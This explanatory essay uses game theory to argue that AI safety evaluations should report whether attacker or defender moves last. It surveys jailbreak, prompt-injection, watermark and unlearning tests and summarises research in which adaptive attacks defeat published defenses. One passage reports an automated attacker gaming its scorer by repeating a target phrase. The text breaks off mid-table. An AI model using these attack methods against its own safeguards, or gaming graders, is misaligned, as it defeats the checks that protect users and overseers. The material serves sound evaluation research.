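# The order of moves in AI safety evaluations and its effect on reported safety

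## What does a safety evaluation assume about who moves last?

A safety evaluation of an AI system tests how well a safeguard holds up when somebody tries to defeat it. The safeguard might be a filter that screens what users type into a chatbot, training that teaches a model to refuse certain requests, or a hidden statistical mark in the text a model writes. Evaluators attack the safeguard and report the share of attacks that succeed. Developers use that number when deciding whether to release a system, and outsiders use it to compare systems.

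A reported attack success rate depends on how success is measured and on the order in which the attacker and defender made their choices. An attacker who has spent a week probing a filter can aim at its gaps, but someone who wrote an attack before the filter existed could not have done so. A reported success rate of 1% could come from either situation, and evaluators often do not say which one they tested. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, has precise terms for the difference.

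### Four kinds of safety measure

A jailbreak is a prompt that a user writes to get around a developer's limits on a model's output, such as its refusal to give dangerous instructions. To test a defense against jailbreaks, an evaluator applies an attack to each request in a set of forbidden requests and counts how often the model complies.

In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads while it works for someone else, such as a web page or an email. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, their taxonomy of attacks for the US standards institute NIST, that this works because language models receive data and instructions through the same channel. The usual test gives an agent (a program in which a model acts through tools such as email) a legitimate task, plants an instruction in the data, and counts how often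 the agent carries out the attacker's task.

Definitions of prompt injection vary. The NIST taxonomy also counts a user's own attempt to override a system's instructions, and reserves "indirect" for planted instructions. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) defines a jailbreaker as a user working against the model's designer and a prompt injector as an outsider working against the user. This distinction is more useful for thinking about move order because a jailbreaker reads every reply, while someone who plants text in a web page may never find out what the agent did with it.

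A watermark is a hidden pattern that a developer puts into a model's output so that a detector can recognise the output later. Watermark tests measure how often the detector still recognises marked text after someone has tried to remove the mark (erasure), and how often it accepts text the model didn't write after someone has added the mark to it (forgery).

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has certain knowledge or shows traces of certain data. Retraining the model without the data does this exactly but takes a lot of computation. Methods that need less computation adjust the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, and only approximate this result. In a simple test, evaluators ask the model about the removed material and count the correct answers. In a harder test, they first try to bring the knowledge back.

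### From a success rate to a safety margin

The attack success rate is the share of attacks, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker reaches the goal. The two rates can be very different. In an invented example, an evaluator tries 20 attacks on each of 50 forbidden tasks, and 30 of the 1,000 attacks work. The rate counted by attack is 3%. If the 30 successes fall on 25 different tasks, the rate counted by task is 50%.

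Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a successful attack, which is harder for language models than for image classifiers. An image classifier either mislabels a picture or doesn't, but whether text is harmful is a judgment, which evaluators usually leave to another language model. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists several problems with this. Many automated judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. An attack can also fool the judge along with the model, so that the evaluator records a success as a failure. And if a developer builds the judge into the defense and blocks whatever it flags, the defense gets a perfect score because the judge has already screened every output it is asked to grade.

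The tolerated rate is the highest attack success rate that whoever deploys the system is willing to accept. No test can supply it. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend any level of acceptable risk, on the grounds that it depends too heavily on the application, and it's easy to see why: the operator of a homework helper and the operator of an agent that can move money will not pick the same figure. The safety margin is then a subtraction:

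safety margin = tolerated attack success rate − measured attack success rate

If the tolerated rate is 5% and the measured rate is 2% (both invented), the margin is 3 percentage points. A negative margin means that the defense fails. The subtraction only makes sense if both rates describe the same situation. The tolerated rate applies after release, when real attackers have access to the system, but the measured rate comes from a test in which the evaluator decided what the attackers could see and do.

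### Three assumptions in every test

A side commits when it makes a choice it cannot change before the other side acts. Developers can and do patch their systems later, so their commitment only has to last until the attacker has had a turn. Every test of a safety measure determines which side commits last, what that side has observed by then, and how many attempts it gets. Security researchers normally state these assumptions in a threat model, which describes the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. If a test has no written threat model, its design still determines them.

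Nasr and colleagues consider three levels of attacker access. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and internal states, and can compute how a small change to the input would shift the output. A black-box attacker can only send inputs, but in the less strict version also sees the model's numerical scores for each possible next word. In the stricter version, the attacker sees only the finished text, roughly as an ordinary chatbot user does.

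The attempt budget is the limit on an attacker's tries, queries, hours or computation. Budgets vary widely. GCG, a standard automated attack, searches for a short string of text to append to a request. It queries the model 512 times at each of 500 steps, for a total of 256,000 queries, to produce a suffix of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). A person typing by hand might give up after fifty queries. Vassilev and colleagues warn that current evaluations may underestimate what attackers with "more time, resourcing, or luck" can achieve.

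In practice, an attacker's ability to observe the defense is hard to separate from its query budget. Each query a black-box attacker makes is both an attempt and a look at the defense, so an attacker with only one attempt cannot use what it reveals. An evaluator who grants black-box access but allows one attempt per request therefore gives the attacker almost no opportunity to learn from observation.

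### Order in time and order of information

In game theory, a player moves last if it knows the other player's move when choosing its own, and choosing later in time is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* illustrates this with two competing firms planning marketing campaigns. One firm may settle its campaign months before the other, but if neither knows the other's choice when it makes its own, the game is simultaneous. Chess is sequential because each player sees the opponent's last move before replying. It would be a different game if the players called out their moves from separate rooms without hearing each other.

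A later move made without seeing the earlier one counts as simultaneous. Suppose a company finishes a filter in May and hires a team in June to write jailbreaks, but gives the team no description of the filter and no access to it. The team can't adapt its jailbreaks to the filter, so the result is little evidence of what an attacker could do after a month with the product.

The same distinction applies within a single conversation. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) studies attacks on language models that grade other models' answers. It allows conversations of several turns, but the attacker writes the whole history before sending it. The study leaves for future work the longer game in which the attacker reads each reply before writing the next turn.

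When one side sees the other's choice before making its own, the situation is a Stackelberg game, named after the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who described it in 1934 for firms choosing how much to produce. The leader commits first, and the follower responds after seeing that commitment. *Distributed Containment of a Compromised Agent through Repulsive Cages* (Petruzziello, Fioravanti and Oliva, 2026), a paper on hijacked drones, gives the standard definitions, in which the follower's best response is the available action that benefits it most given what the leader has done, and the leader has to anticipate that response when choosing. In a safety test, ASR(d, a) is the success rate of attack a against defense d. If the defender leads with d, the attacker's best response is the attack a that maximizes ASR(d, a). If the attacker leads with a, the defender's best response is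 the defense d that minimizes it.

A table of results doesn't show whether the attacker or the defender moved last. Papers on defenses typically print a grid, with defenses down the side, attacks across the top and a success rate in each cell. Game theorists call this kind of grid the strategic form and contrast it with a tree, which shows who chooses when and with what knowledge. One grid can correspond to several trees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that an analyst who does not specify the tree will reach unreliable conclusions when the order of play matters.

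### A filter tested on last year's jailbreaks

In a hypothetical example, a company wants a filter that blocks jailbreaks before they reach its chatbot. It has a list of 500 jailbreaks that people posted online last year, each with a different forbidden request. Its engineers study the list, build the filter and then test it on the same 500 prompts. Ten of them, or 2%, get a harmful answer. The company had decided to tolerate 5%, so it reports a comfortable margin and releases the product.

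The attackers wrote those 500 jailbreaks a year ago to attack an earlier system. The company's engineers then saw the attacks and responded, so the attackers are the leaders and the company is the follower. In the extreme case, a filter that blocked only exact copies of the 500 prompts would achieve an attack success rate of 0%, but it wouldn't stop a prompt with one word changed.

After release, the order reverses. The company has committed to its filter, and anyone with an account can test which prompts it blocks and reword them. Suppose that within a month attackers get harmful answers to 200 of the same 500 requests.

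| Invented figures | Test before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Leader (commits first) | Attackers, through last year's list | Company, through its filter |
| Follower (observes, then responds) | Company | Attackers |
| Attempts per request | 1 | Up to 200 |
| Attack success rate | 2% | 40% |
| Tolerated rate | 5% | 5% |
| Safety margin | +3 points | −35 points |

The filter is the same in both columns, but the attackers now respond to it and have up to 200 tries instead of one. These figures alone don't show how much of the 38-point difference comes from each change. To find out, an evaluator would have to vary the two separately.

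The company could improve the test by keeping part of its list away from the engineers. If they had never seen the 500 test prompts, they could not have tailored the filter to them. The defender would lose the advantage of moving last, and the test would come closer to a simultaneous game. But the attackers would still have no chance to respond to the filter.

Last year's list is a static attack set, meaning its attacks were collected before the defense existed or without regard to it. The rewording that users do after release is an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs or optimizes against the particular defense. Some tests fall between the two, such as running a general-purpose search like GCG against the defended model. The search tailors the wording of each attack to that model, but its procedure is fixed beforehand and takes no account of how the defense works. Nasr and colleagues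 do not count this as adaptive, and I think they are right, because a person attacking the same system would change the procedure once it stopped working.

A static attack set can still show that a filter fails, because an attacker who can see the filter can also replay the old attacks. A good score is much weaker evidence that the filter is safe. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 published defenses and achieved success rates above 90% against most of them, though most had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

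### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers faced the same question and chose to assume that the attacker moves last. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. The second was that a cipher must not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. Engineers now call this Kerckhoffs's principle and state it as the rule that a system should stay secure when everything about it except a replaceable key is public. The American mathematician Claude Shannon later put it as "the enemy knows the system".

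The reasons were practical. The telegraph had greatly increased the number of military messages, so armies needed ciphers that many people could use in the field. The enemy could capture a codebook along with the soldier carrying it. An army that loses a key can quickly issue a new one, but if it loses the secret of its whole cipher, it has to design another and distribute it to everyone. Designers therefore did better to rely on a small secret that was easy to replace. Engineers later found that open designs also let outsiders find mistakes.

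In game theory terms, Kerckhoffs's principle makes the defender the leader and lets the attacker see everything but the key. It doesn't set how many attempts the attacker gets. Kerckhoffs's first rule comes closer to that, since it requires a cipher to be unbreakable in practice, if not mathematically, and whether a cipher meets that standard depends on how much effort an attacker can make. Nasr and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs for assuming both that the attacker knows the design and that the attacker has ample computing power. They want to learn whether a defense works at all, and allowing only a modest number of attempts could make a weak defense look strong.

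Tests of AI defenses often depart from this standard. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that most headline security figures for the agent defenses it covers come from static benchmarks, such as the fixed set of injections in AgentDojo, a widely used test suite for agents. Exceptions include the defenses CaMeL and Progent, whose developers attacked parts of their own systems.

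A fixed list of attacks is appealing largely because it is easy to run and gives every team the same test, whereas an adaptive test needs someone skilled to study each defense and try to break it. For image classifiers, software could do most of that work, because the attacker's goal could be written as a formula to optimize. Rando and colleagues point out that there is no such formula for language models, that almost any text is a possible attack, and that people working by hand still find stronger attacks than automated methods do. Vassilev and colleagues nevertheless want researchers who propose a defense to try to break it themselves, and they observe that defenses tested less rigorously often look very powerful until someone tries an attack their designers had not foreseen.

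Evaluators who lack the resources to run the adaptive test can at least report which order of moves they tested. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* does this in its limitations section, which states that the paper does not assume the attacker fully knows the defense, and that an attacker who knew the filtering rules and optimized against them would be a stronger threat than the one it measured.

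## When does moving last change the result, and when does it not?

Reporting who moved last is useful only if the other order would have produced a different result, which is not always the case. If one attack works better than all the others against every available defense, attackers will choose it whether or not they have seen the defense. The mathematician John von Neumann settled much of the general question in 1928, and a table with two defenses and two attacks is enough to show the reasoning.

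### The minimax inequality

As before, ASR(d, a) is the success rate of attack a against defense d. Suppose the defender wants this number as low as possible and the attacker wants it as high as possible. They are then playing a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is always the other side's loss.

If the attacker moves last, every defense meets the attack that works best against it. A careful defender looks up that worst case for each defense and picks the defense where it is lowest. The result is the minimax value, the lowest attack success rate the defender can guarantee when the attacker responds as well as possible:

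min_d max_a ASR(d, a)

If the defender moves last, every attack meets the defense that handles it best, and the attacker picks the attack that still does well:

max_a min_d ASR(d, a)

The minimax inequality states that the defender-last value is never higher than the attacker-last value:

max_a min_d ASR(d, a) ≤ min_d max_a ASR(d, a)

To prove it, write the success rates in a grid with a row for each defense and a column for each attack. For any defense d and attack a,

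min_d′ ASR(d′, a) ≤ ASR(d, a) ≤ max_a′ ASR(d, a′)

because no entry is below the lowest number in its column or above the highest number in its row. Every column minimum is therefore at most every row maximum, and this includes the largest column minimum and the smallest row maximum. So in a zero-sum game, moving last never hurts. How much it helps depends on the numbers in the grid.

### One table, four results

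In an invented example, a company can run one of two jailbreak filters, D1 or D2, and attackers can use one of two kinds of attack, A1 or A2.

| Attack success rate (invented) | A1 | A2 | Worst case for the defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 5% | 90% | 90% |
| D2 | 80% | 10% | 80% |
| Best case for the defender | 5% | 10% | |

If the company commits first, attackers answer D1 with A2 and D2 with A1. The company does better with D2, so the minimax value is 80%. If the attackers commit first, the company answers A1 with D1 and A2 with D2. The attackers do better with A2, so the value is 10%, which is 70 points lower even though the four underlying numbers are the same.

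Suppose the company collected examples of A1, built D1 to stop them and tested D1 on A1 alone. It would report 5%, lower even than the defender-last value. Attackers who knew they had to commit first would have chosen A2, but whoever wrote the old examples of A1 was not choosing an attack to withstand the defender's response. A static attack set can therefore make a defense look safer than the order of moves alone would.

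None of the four cells is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither side gains by changing its own choice alone. Attackers facing D1 switch to A2, the company switches to D2, the attackers go back to A1, and the company goes back to D1. An evaluator who tested after each change would record 90%, 10%, 80% and 5%. Whichever side could update faster would spend more time in the cells that favor it.

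### Randomizing in secret

The company can get out of this cycle by drawing a filter at random for each request, as long as the attacker has to choose an attack without knowing which filter was drawn. Game theorists call a fixed choice a pure strategy and a random choice with set probabilities a mixed strategy.

If the company uses D1 with probability p, A1 succeeds in 80 − 75p percent of cases and A2 in 10 + 80p percent. Raising p makes A1 weaker and A2 stronger, so the company's worst case is lowest where the two are equal:

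80 − 75p = 10 + 80p, so p = 70/155, or 45.2%

Both attacks then succeed 46.1% of the time. The same calculation for the attackers shows that if they use A1 51.6% of the time, they succeed 46.1% of the time whichever filter the company runs. *Leakage and Protocol Composition in a Game-Theoretic Perspective* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2018) gives a formula for the mix in any two-by-two game of this kind, and it yields the same 45.2%.

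The two sides reach the same number because of von Neumann's minimax theorem. If each side has finitely many options, the game is zero-sum and both sides may randomize, then

max_α min_δ U(δ, α) = min_δ max_α U(δ, α)

where δ and α are the defender's and the attacker's probabilities and U is the expected success rate. Game theorists call this common number the value of the game. For tables with more rows and columns, a computer finds the defender's mix by linear programming, a standard method for optimizing under linear constraints. It looks for the smallest v such that no attack has an expected success rate above v.

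A company that tolerated a 50% success rate could honestly report any of four margins. This rate is high, and is used here so that the margin changes sign.

| What the evaluator assumes | Attack success rate | Safety margin at 50% tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| D1 faces A1 only | 5% | +45 points |
| Defender moves last | 10% | +40 points |
| Both randomize, and neither sees the other's draw | 46.1% | +3.9 points |
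| Attacker moves last, against a fixed filter | 80% | −30 points |

The company can publish the 45.2% without losing anything, because an attacker who knows the probabilities but not the draw still gets 46.1% from either attack. Conitzer (2016) points out in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* that in zero-sum games, the best mixed strategy to commit to openly is also a Nash equilibrium strategy for simultaneous play. In his example, rock-paper-scissors, announcing "rock" is a bad idea, but announcing that you will pick each option a third of the time gives the opponent no advantage. This fits Kerckhoffs's principle well, since the probabilities are part of the public design and each draw is a key that the company replaces with every request.

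The theorem covers only the options in the table. If we add an attack A3 that succeeds 85% of the time against both filters, the value is 85% in either order, with or without randomization. A test of D1 on A1 alone still gives 5%, but since the order of moves no longer matters, that low score comes entirely from a missing attack. Nobody can list every possible attack on a language model, so a mixed strategy computed from known attacks guarantees its value only against those attacks.

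### Draws that the attacker can see, and second tries

A fixed filter is a pure strategy even if the model behind it picks its words at random, because the percentages in the table already average over that randomness. To get from 80% to 46.1%, the company has to choose at random between defenses that fail against different attacks, and hide its choice from the attacker.

Suppose the attacker finds out which filter is running before choosing an attack. If the company keeps the same draw for a whole session, a harmless probe could reveal it, since the two filters might word their refusals differently or take different amounts of time to answer. The attacker then answers D1 with A2 and D2 with A1, and succeeds in 80 + 10p percent of cases. The company's best choice is p = 0, always running D2, which brings the attacker's success rate back to 80%. With the mix that was optimal in secret, attackers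 would succeed 84.5% of the time, so randomizing in view of the attacker is slightly worse for the company than not randomizing. Conitzer makes the general point that a player can benefit from committing to a mixed strategy, but not from drawing a pure strategy at random and then letting the opponent see it.

Retries do similar damage even when every draw stays hidden. If the attacker gets n tries, each against a fresh draw, and the tries succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one success is

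1 − (1 − 0.461)^n

The chance that at least one try succeeds is 71% for two tries and 95.5% for five, so the margin falls from +3.9 points to −21 points at the second try. These figures assume independent tries. Real tries on the same request are not fully independent, since a request that fails once is more likely to be a hard one, so the true chances could be lower. Keeping one hidden draw for the whole session doesn't solve the problem. An attacker who tries A1 once and A2 once then succeeds about 86% of the time, because one of the two attacks will suit whichever filter was drawn. The 46.1% rate applies to a single try, so a company can compare it only with a tolerated rate that is also for a single try.

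### The adversarial-examples game

Researchers have studied these questions most closely for image classifiers. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier mislabels it. The standard defense is adversarial training, in which developers train the classifier on such inputs. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, write its usual form as

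min_θ E [ max_{‖η‖ ≤ ε} ℓ(f_θ(x + η), y) ]

Here f_θ is the classifier with parameters θ, x is an image and y is its correct label. The attacker adds a change η of size at most ε to the image. The loss ℓ measures how wrong the classifier's answer is, and E is the average over images. The maximum is inside the minimum, so the attacker moves last and knows θ before choosing η for each image.

In practice, developers alternate between finding attacks on the current classifier and adjusting the classifier to resist them. Whether this process can converge depends on whether the game has an equilibrium in pure strategies.

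Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters: How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, proved that the game between a deterministic classifier and a deterministic attacker has no Nash equilibrium if the attacker is penalized for changing images. They considered one penalty on the share of images changed and another on the average size of the changes. Under either penalty, the attacker changes only images close enough to the classifier's decision boundary to be worth attacking. The defender's best response is to relabel the region that the attacked images came from, but this creates a new boundary with new images near it, so after each round of training a different attack works better. They conclude that the minimax inequality is strict, which means that an attack that has to work against an unknown classifier can never do as well as one fitted to a known classifier.

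The penalty for changing an image matters for the proof. Without it, the attacker loses nothing by pushing every image toward the boundary, including those that can't cross it. Pinot and colleagues show a case with two overlapping bell curves in which both curves shift inward, the best boundary stays where it was, and the game has an equilibrium. They consider this case trivial because it requires an attacker with no reason to avoid pointless work. That seems fair for attackers who pay for queries or want to stay undetected.

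They also proved that for any single classifier, some random mixture of two classifiers has a lower worst-case risk. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, they trained one classifier adversarially and a second on attacks against the first, then chose between them at random. Under an attack that used the exact probabilities, the mixture labeled 55% of images correctly, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 83% to 80%. A stronger attack could lower the 55%, so it is an upper limit on the mixture's accuracy against a best response.

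Pinot and colleagues left open whether the advantage of moving last disappears when both sides randomize. Von Neumann's theorem doesn't settle this directly, because both sides have infinitely many options. In *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021), Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues proved that the advantage does disappear for any bounded loss that meets a mild continuity condition. The lowest risk a randomized classifier can guarantee against an attacker who knows its probabilities then equals the highest risk an attacker can force without seeing the classifier.

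Their small example is much like the two-by-two table. Half of the data is at 0 and labeled "minus". The other half is split between −1 and +1 and labeled "plus". The attacker can move any point by up to 1. One classifier labels a point "plus" only if it is to the left of −1/2, and the other only if it is to the right of +1/2.

- Either classifier, used alone against an attacker who knows it, is wrong every time.
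- A coin flip between them is wrong three quarters of the time, because an attacker who moves a point away from 0 has to guess a direction and is right half the time.
- If the attacker commits first to always moving points from 0 to +1, the defender picks the classifier that ignores that side and is wrong only half the time.
- If the attacker also flips a coin for the direction, the error rate is three quarters whichever classifier the defender picks.

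The practical gains have been smaller than the example suggests. On CIFAR-10, the mixtures that Meunier and colleagues trained beat ordinary adversarial training by a little more than one percentage point. Training took about four times as long with two classifiers and twelve times as long with four. Their theorem guarantees that good mixtures exist but doesn't provide a way to find one. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) later proposed an algorithm for finding one and proved that an idealized, continuous-time version converges to an equilibrium.

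All of this assumes that the attacker maximizes the quantity the defender cares about, and Robey and colleagues show that the usual training method breaks this assumption. The user cares about the error, which is 0 or 1 for each image. Gradient methods need a smooth quantity, so developers replace the error with a surrogate loss such as cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. The surrogate is an upper bound on the error, so a defender who lowers it also limits the error, but an attacker can raise it without causing any errors.

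Robey and colleagues construct a case in which an attacker who maximizes cross-entropy picks a change to an image that fails to cause an error, although another available change would cause one. With ten labels, for example, one change spreads the classifier's probabilities almost evenly, with 11% on the correct label, 9% on one wrong label and 10% on each of the others. The classifier still gives the right answer, but the cross-entropy is high, at about 2.2. The other change puts 49% on the correct label and 51% on a wrong one, so the classifier gives the wrong answer, but the cross-entropy is only about 0.7.

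If the attacker maximizes a surrogate loss instead of the number of errors, the evaluator will report too low an attack success rate even though the attacker moved last. Any equality between the two orders then holds for the surrogate, not for the errors. Robey and colleagues suggest giving the two sides different objectives. The defender still minimizes the surrogate, while the attacker tries each wrong label in turn and maximizes the gap between its score and the right label's score. Their attack matched AutoAttack, a strong and much more complicated standard test. The problem is harder for language models because, as Rando and colleagues noted, nobody has a formula for harmful text to optimize.

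### When committing first is an advantage

A surrogate loss unintentionally keeps the two sides' objectives from being exact opposites, but the real goals of attackers and defenders often aren't exact opposites either. For example, an attacker may worry about losing an account, and a company may worry about the cost of its safeguards. In such cases, the minimax inequality no longer guarantees that moving last is at least as good as moving first, and committing first can be an advantage.

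Suppose the operator of a chatbot can pay staff to review accounts after the fact. A review doesn't undo the harm from an attack, but the attacker loses the account. The operator starts with 3 points, loses 2 if there is an attack, and loses 1 if it reviews. The attacker gains 1 point from an unreviewed attack and loses 1 from a reviewed one.

| Operator's payoff, attacker's payoff (invented) | Attack | No attack |
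|---|---|---|
| No review | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Review | 0, −1 | 2, 0 |

If neither side sees the other's choice, the operator scores one point more by not reviewing, whatever the attacker does. The attacker can work this out, so it attacks, and the operator gets 1 point. This is the only Nash equilibrium. If the operator can bind itself to reviewing and the attacker sees this, the attacker stays away and the operator gets 2. The operator does better still with a mixed commitment, such as reviewing a random 51% of accounts. The attacker's expected payoff from attacking is then 0.49 − 0.51 = −0.02, so it still stays away, and the operator gets 2.49.

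The operator's payoffs come from a standard example that Conitzer uses to explain the value of commitment. Merely announcing a policy of reviews would achieve nothing, because the operator would always be tempted to skip the review and save the point, and the attacker would know it.

As the operator lowers the share of reviewed accounts toward 50%, its payoff approaches 2.5. At exactly 50% the attacker is indifferent, so the result depends on which option it chooses. Game theorists often assume it chooses the one that suits the leader, here the operator. *Pure or Unstable*, a 2026 paper on how robust such commitments are, calls the outcome by its usual name, a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. The assumption is optimistic for security planning, but the operator can avoid relying on it by reviewing slightly more than half the accounts, which reduces its payoff very little.

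A leader who can commit to a mixed strategy always does at least as well as in her best Nash equilibrium, because she can commit to the strategy she plays there. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (2024) includes this argument and adds that a leader limited to pure strategies may do better or worse. The guarantee assumes that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor. Without that assumption, the leader's payoff can fall anywhere in a range, but Conitzer reports that Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir proved in 2010 that this range is still at least as favorable as the one for Nash equilibria. A computer can also find the best commitment easily. In Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm's 2006 method, the leader takes each possible response by the follower, computes the best mixed strategy that makes the follower want to respond that way,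 and keeps the best of the results.

The operator only benefits if the attacker can see the commitment. The economist Kyle Bagwell showed in 1995 that even slightly unreliable observation can eliminate the advantage. Suppose the attacker gets a signal about whether the operator reviews accounts, and the signal is wrong 1% of the time. An attacker who is certain that the operator reviews will treat a contrary signal as an error and stay away. But then the operator can stop reviewing and get 3 points, so the attacker has no reason to be certain. The only pure-strategy equilibrium is the original one, in which the operator doesn't review and the attacker attacks.

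This result depends on excluding randomization. With the same 1% error, the example also has an equilibrium in which the operator reviews 99% of the time and the attacker attacks about half the time after seeing a signal of no review. The operator then gets about 1.99 points, almost as much as with a perfectly visible commitment to reviewing. So a deterrent can still work when the signal is noisy, though the operator can't count on the better equilibrium.

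An attack success rate also doesn't measure deterrence. Evaluators attack because it is their job, so they will record the same success rate whether or not the operator reviews accounts afterward. A company that relies on deterrence would need evidence about how many people attempt attacks.

### Moves that rule out other moves

The proof of the minimax inequality assumes that both sides have the same options in either order. That assumption fails if an early move can block a later one. In the table of filters, suppose that installing D1 first disconnects the tool that A2 needs. If the company moves first, it installs D1, the attackers are left with A1, and the success rate is 5%. Suppose also that launching A1 first disables a component that D1 needs. If the attackers move first, they launch A1, the company is left with D2, and the success rate is 80%. Each side now prefers to go first, and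 the inequality is reversed.

*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Information-Flow Control via Protocol Composition* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2018) uses preemptive moves, which remove an opponent's options, to explain why moving first is an advantage in many familiar games but not in the games it studies. For AI systems, the question is whether a defender can remove an attacker's option altogether. Taking away an agent's access to email blocks any attack that has to send an email. Training the agent to ignore suspicious instructions leaves the option in place and only changes how likely the attack is to succeed.

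### Order and visibility

Readers can't tell who moves last from the term "Stackelberg game" alone, because researchers use "leader", the player who moves first, for either side. Pinot and colleagues analyze the game in which the defender commits first. Meunier and colleagues also study the game in which the attacker commits first. Alvim and colleagues list the defender as the first player, following the literature on security games, but they let either side move first. Some games have more than two stages. In watermarking, for example, the developer marks a text, an attacker edits it, and the developer then runs a detector.

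Alvim and colleagues study information-leakage games, in which a system handles a secret and an attacker tries to guess it from the system's output. They separate the order of moves from what the attacker knows when interpreting that output. In one case, a program compares a password with the user's guess bit by bit and stops at the first mismatch, so the time it takes reveals how many bits matched before it stopped. If the program checks the bits in a random order, the attacker learns less from the same timing, provided they don't know that order.

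Their main example uses a one-bit secret, so a blind guess is right half the time. The defender chooses between two programs and the attacker between two inputs. The attacker might learn which program is running before choosing the input, after choosing it but before interpreting the output, or never. The table gives the chance that the attacker guesses the secret correctly when both sides play as well as they can.

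| Chance of guessing the secret | Defender commits first | Simultaneous | Attacker commits first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker knows the program when reading the output | 100% | 80% | 66.7% |
| Attacker never learns the program | 71.4% | 71.4% | 50% |

In the top row, changing only the order of moves changes the result by 33 points. In both entries of the simultaneous column, the attacker picks the input without knowing the program. Keeping the program hidden afterward lowers the result from 80% to 71.4%, because the attacker is less sure what the output means. In the bottom row, the first two entries are equal because an attacker who chooses second without seeing the defender's choice is in the same position as in simultaneous play. In the last entry, the defender sees the attacker's input and then draws a program at random, and the attacker does no better than a blind guess.

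That last result has no counterpart in the table of filters, where a defender who has seen the attack picks the better filter and has no reason to randomize. In a leakage game, randomness helps even the side that moves last, because it makes the output itself noisier. The difference matters when evaluators choose what to hide in a test. A jailbreaker who has already received a harmful answer gains nothing from learning which filter was running, but someone trying to reconstruct private training data from a model's noisy answers may gain a lot from knowing how the noise was made.

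Whether a defender should move last or hide its choice depends on the system. In the main example, moving last in full view is slightly better for the defender. The attacker learns the secret 66.7% of the time, compared with 71.4% when the defender moves simultaneously and hides its choice. Alvim and colleagues then change one of the programs so that, for one of the attacker's inputs, one program prints the secret and the other prints its opposite. If the defender moves last in full view, the attacker now learns the secret every time, because it can see which program was chosen and so knows how to read the output. Moving simultaneously and hiding the program reduces the attacker's success rate to 66.7%.

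## How far do jailbreak and prompt-injection results change when the attacker moves last?

The minimax inequality gives the direction of the change, but finding its size requires measuring success rates. For language models, the widest set of measurements comes from Nasr and colleagues, who released their study in October 2025 and published it at USENIX Security in 2026. They attacked each of 12 published defenses with methods that could adapt to it.

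### Twelve defenses and four kinds of attacker

Three of the defenses only change the prompt. Spotlighting marks the trusted text with special delimiters and tells the model to focus on it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material so the model doesn't lose track of it. RPO uses an optimizer to find extra prompt text that makes the model refuse known jailbreaks.

Three more defenses train the model on examples of attacks: Circuit Breakers against jailbreaks, and StruQ and MetaSecAlign against prompt injections. Four are filters, separate classifiers that screen the model's inputs or outputs: Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. The last two, Data Sentinel and MELON, rely on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

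Nasr and colleagues describe every adaptive attack as a loop. The attacker proposes some candidate texts, scores them against the defended system, selects the promising ones and updates its approach before the next round. They ran four versions of this loop:

- A gradient method, GCG, which they used only against RPO.
- A reinforcement-learning method, in which a language model without safety training gets five tries at a target and sees the reply and a score after each one. It runs 32 such sessions per target and adjusts its own parameters toward whatever scored well.
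- A search method, in which one language model rewrites the best past attempts, eight at a time, and another grades the results from 1 to 10. A plain record of success or failure would have given the search nothing to build on. It could query the target up to 800 times.
- A contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants typed injections into a web page and watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it ran.

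Automated attacks sometimes exploit the scoring rather than a weakness in the defense. In the StruQ test, where the attacker has to make the model print a certain phrase, the reinforcement-learning method earned a high score by repeating the phrase many times, because language models tend to echo repeated text. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

### Success rates before and after

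MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time. When the attacker instead searched for prompts that would beat the defense, the rate rose to 96%. If an operator tolerated a 5% rate (an invented figure), the defense would go from 3 points under the limit to 91 points over it. Against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, the fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, and the search succeeded more than 95% of the time. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, a reinforcement learning attack succeeded 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers and 98% of the time against RPO. Reinforcement learning also beat StruQ in every case tested. Three of the filters let through at least 90% of the search's attacks, and PIGuard let through 71%.

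These figures depend on the model behind the defense. For the defenses tested on AgentDojo, Nasr and colleagues also ran the fixed attack template and the search against undefended models, which allows a fairer comparison.

| Defense | Fixed template, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
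| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
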